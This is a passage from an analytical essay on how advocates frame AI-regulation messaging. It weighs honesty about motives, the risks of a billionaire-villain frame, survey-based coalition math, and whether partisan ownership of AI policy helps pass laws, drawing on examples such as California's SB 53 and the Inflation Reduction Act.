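The institute could fairly reply that every message leaves something out, and that its purpose is to explain bias and unfair treatment. Most people who use its advice presumably think those are the main problems, so they aren't hiding anything. But someone who privately thinks AI is likely to kill everyone would mislead listeners by using the same words. A reasonable test is whether listeners would feel tricked if they later learned the speaker's real reasons. A campaigner would pass this test if she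 began with jobs and children but also said that extinction worries her most. The script that worked in Engagious's focus groups came close to this by ending with future catastrophes.

Simplifying can also introduce mistakes. One of the institute's sample messages says that insurers' software treats patients with low past spending as high risk and therefore denies them care. In the best-known case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019, software treated low spending as a sign of low need. Black patients got lower risk scores, and therefore less extra help, than equally sick white patients. The injustice is real, but an opponent who spotted the error could use it to dismiss the rest of the message.

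### Uniting people against someone

The billionaire frame may reduce hostility between voters by directing it at billionaires, but that creates new opponents, including companies that might have supported a moderate law. California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's support, and Culpepper argues that lawmakers have more room to act when companies disagree in public. A campaign that attacks all the companies gives them a reason to unite.

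Officials may resist too. Stone found that 80% of the British public distrusted the government's ability to control AI. A message about captured elites could deepen that distrust while asking voters to support a new government regulator. Naming villains could also put the people named at risk. Altman's home has been attacked, though no evidence links those attacks to this kind of message.

Supporters of the frame can answer that much of the industry will fight strong rules even if asked politely, and that public anger is the usual way to defeat a well-funded lobby. They can also propose a remedy when they name a villain. Stone cites research by Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes, covering more than 70 countries, which found that exposing wrongdoing without offering recourse tends to leave people resigned. He advises politicians to talk mostly about British investment and control, and to save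 "US tech billionaires" for when they need to mobilize people, partly to avoid a needless fight with the United States.

### When the bill gets specific

Broad agreement can hide disputes that appear only when someone drafts a law. In the British survey, 78% of people supported government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems and 10% opposed them, but another AI policy, sharing anonymized health records with private companies, split people 48% to 41% against. A party that promised to "put safety first" would still have to take a side on health records.

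Stone also describes a coalition for regulation that combines Alarmed Populists, well-informed skeptics and people who are hopeful about AI but want rules. He expects the Alarmed Populists to turn toward banning AI if protection never comes, and the hopeful group to leave if the campaign sounds like "stop AI". The three groups add up to 48.6% of the public, slightly short of the majority he claims, so the coalition needs to keep all of them.

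However, details don't always divide people. When one of the dial-test messages called for an independent regulator that could inspect AI systems and shut down dangerous ones, ratings from all six groups of listeners rose by 11 to 18 points in 12 seconds, and the spread between the groups narrowed from 8.1 points to 2.7. But the listeners heard no argument against the proposal, and an opponent would have mentioned its cost or asked what counts as unsafe. Advocates could better judge whether agreement will last by testing the actual bill alongside the best case against it.

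### Why some division may help

Reducing division isn't always a good goal. Abolishing slavery divided Americans far more than ignoring it would have. Tech Policy Press' *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, an interview about the megastudy, makes the point that not all polarization is undesirable and that the word can hide what is at stake. Open disagreement between parties also gives voters a real choice, and news coverage of it gives them a reason to pay attention to an issue they would otherwise ignore.

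A party that owns an issue can also pass laws on it alone. In 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without Republican votes, 51 to 50 in the Senate, where the vice president broke the tie, and 220 to 207 in the House. If Democrats had waited for the two parties to agree on climate change, the law probably still would not have passed.

The law's later history weakens the argument, because a law that only one party supports may not outlast that party's majority. In July 2025 Republicans ended or cut back many of the law's tax credits in a bill that also passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with no Democratic votes.

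Making AI a Democratic issue would also help the party less in Congress than making climate change one did. Democrats passed the 2022 climate law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited mostly to taxes and spending. Tax credits for solar panels qualify, but a rule requiring companies to test their models before release probably wouldn't. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could still veto them.

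Party ownership of AI could make those votes harder to get. Stone advises British politicians that no party owns the issue yet and that the first to claim it credibly will gain an asset. But in Merkley and Stecula's research on climate, cues from Democratic leaders seem to have driven Republicans away. A party that claims AI prominently enough to win votes may lose the cross-party support that Stone wants to build.

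One-party rule makes the trade-off easier in some states. Democrats in California and New York didn't need Republican votes to pass their AI safety laws, and they could pass stricter ones the same way, though federal law could still preempt them.
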